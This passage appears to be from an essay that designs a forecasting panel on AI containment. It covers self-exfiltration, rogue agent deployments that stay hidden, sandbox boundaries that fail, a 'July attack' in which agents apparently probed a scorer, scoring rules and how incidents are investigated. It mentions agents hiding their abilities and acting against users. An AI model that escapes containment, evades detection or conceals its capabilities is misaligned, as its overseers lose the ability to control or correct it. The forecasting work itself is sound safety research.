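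Question 3 is about an event, whereas AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines self-exfiltration as an AI's *ability* to copy itself outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. An AI could have that ability for years without using it.

The answer to question 4 depends mostly on how long an agent must stay hidden. In its May report, METR called small rogue deployments plausible. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview about the report, dropped the "plausibly" and said that models could operate them successfully. According to the Meetup abstract for a METR researcher's talk, the agents lacked the means to avoid detection "indefinitely". An agent that hid for eight days would fit all three descriptions and would resolve the question as yes.

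None of the questions is about what the agents wanted, because even a thorough investigation might not produce an agreed answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the July agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's report, published at about the same time, still described them as looking for solutions.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

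| Forecast | Score if the event occurs | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

The score rewards honesty. If an engineer believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the engineer should expect to score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the engineer says, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

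One forecast about a rare event does little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a systems engineer gives a boundary a 5% chance of breaking and a security engineer gives it 20%. If the boundary holds, the systems engineer gets the better score, but the two had given that outcome chances of 95% and 80%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

If each of 20 independent boundaries has a 5% risk of breaking, the chance that none breaks is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If each has a 20% risk, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Seeing no breaks would therefore favour the systems engineer's 5% estimate by about 31 to 1. A single break shouldn't count much against that estimate, because a 5% risk for each boundary gives a 64% chance of at least one break. If all 20 boundaries are copies of one design and fail together, they provide hardly more evidence than one boundary.

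The Brier score barely separates very small probabilities. If a break occurs, an engineer who said 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998 and one who said 1 in 100,000 scores 0.99998, although the second gave the break a hundredth of the probability. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives them 6.9 and 11.5. Organisers who expect such forecasts should report both scores.

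### A panel of the three professions

A panel could consist of 20 systems engineers, 20 hardware engineers and 20 security engineers. Everyone would first answer alone and write down their reasons. The organisers would then circulate the reasons without names or employers, and everyone would answer again. This is close to the Delphi method, except that the organisers would keep each profession's results separate and score both rounds for accuracy. Comparing the scores would show whether sharing reasons made the answers more accurate or just more similar.

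Comparing the answers to questions 1 and 2 would probably be the most revealing. Question 1 is about properly maintained boundaries, and question 2 is about whether boundaries stay properly maintained. If systems and security engineers gave similar answers to question 1 but very different answers to question 2, their dispute would be about operators rather than technology. Different answers to question 1 would mean that they disagree about whether a boundary can hold.

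Before reading anyone's reasons, each engineer could also guess the median answer of the other two professions. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* similarly asked people for their own forecast about stolen weights and, separately, for their prediction of the crowd's forecast. Security engineers might be much less pessimistic than hypervisor designers think.

The reasons experts give for their forecasts are worth collecting, even though they are slow to read. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of them in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They also found that roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between the panel's experts and roughly half from uncertainty within each expert. If containment is similar, sharing reasons could reduce the uncertainty by at most about half, and the rest would remain until outcomes are known.

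The panel should include some superforecasters for comparison, since engineers' experience may not make them better calibrated. Twenty people from each profession are too few to represent it, but comparing the groups' answers could show whether they differ enough to justify a bigger study.

### Disclosure, employers and forecasts that defeat themselves

A question that relies on companies to report their own failures is really about two things:

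chance of a yes = chance of the event × chance that someone discloses and confirms it

If 20% of boundaries break and companies disclose half of the breaks, only 10% of the questions resolve yes. An engineer who correctly forecast 20% would look too pessimistic. Manifold's question about stolen weights has this problem by design. Access to logs would reduce the problem for participating companies, but companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. Questions 2 and 7 depend less on company disclosure, because auditors check for themselves in question 2 and the victim makes the first report in question 7.

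Disclosure can also be slow. Three days after OpenAI announced the July attack, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. The report came out about a month later, so judges ruling at the end of July would not have had it.

Forecasts can prompt action that makes them wrong. If the panel gives one boundary a 30% chance of breaking, its operator may well rebuild it, and should. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected something similar on a larger scale, with early warnings leading to protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe. Organisers could keep the forecasts secret until the year is over, but hiding a serious warning to get cleaner data would be hard to justify. They could instead publish each warning at once, void the question if the operator changes the boundary, and register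 the rebuilt boundary with new forecasts. Voiding these questions removes the riskiest boundaries from the sample, so the panel would look too pessimistic on the rest unless the organisers also tested copies of the originals.

The Brier score does little to protect forecasts from pressure by experts' employers. An engineer who believes the risk is 20% but tells the panel 5% should expect to lose only (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225 points per question, which is small compared with the benefit of staying on good terms with a manager. Someone who sells security products might be tempted to exaggerate the risk instead. The organisers should therefore keep individual answers confidential, ask about financial ties and check whether people with such ties answer differently. Even then, the engineers who know most about a company's sandboxes may not be free to use what they know.

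If people permanently lose control of AI agents, it will be too late to learn from the forecasters' scores, so forecasts have to cover earlier, less damaging events, such as a rogue deployment that lasts a week or an alarm that nobody acts on for a month. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Manifold's question on whether an AI system will be shut down before 2050 due to power-seeking behaviour stood at 66% in May 2025. It came from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for questions about such earlier events. Forecasters who predict smaller failures well could still misjudge the worst one, for instance if agents concealed their abilities and left a reassuring record until people lost control.

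### What reporting and investigation would have to supply

Answering the proposed questions requires records that companies don't routinely publish: how many runs took place behind each boundary, what the settings were before an incident, and when each alert arrived and who saw it. Each incident also needs one permanent identifier, so that nobody counts it more than once.

METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Its May report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and retrain the models to find out what caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take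 weeks or months.

The investigation of the July attack fell well short of this. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but these were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and its response to the incident was out of scope. They could not have answered question 6 under those terms. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators who depend on an invitation will always face that pressure, and any bias it caused would also affect the answer to question 5.

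A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. The reader suggested requiring this by law for incidents above a set severity. For forecasting, that threshold would have to be low enough to include near misses, and investigators would also need to examine a random sample of runs that set off no alarm.

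Investigators should also separate what they have established from what they infer. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach labels each claim about the July attack as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. Judges could use the same labels. If they answered yes to question 1 based on "assessed" evidence and a later finding pointed to a wrong setting, they could mark the answer as corrected and rescore every forecast.
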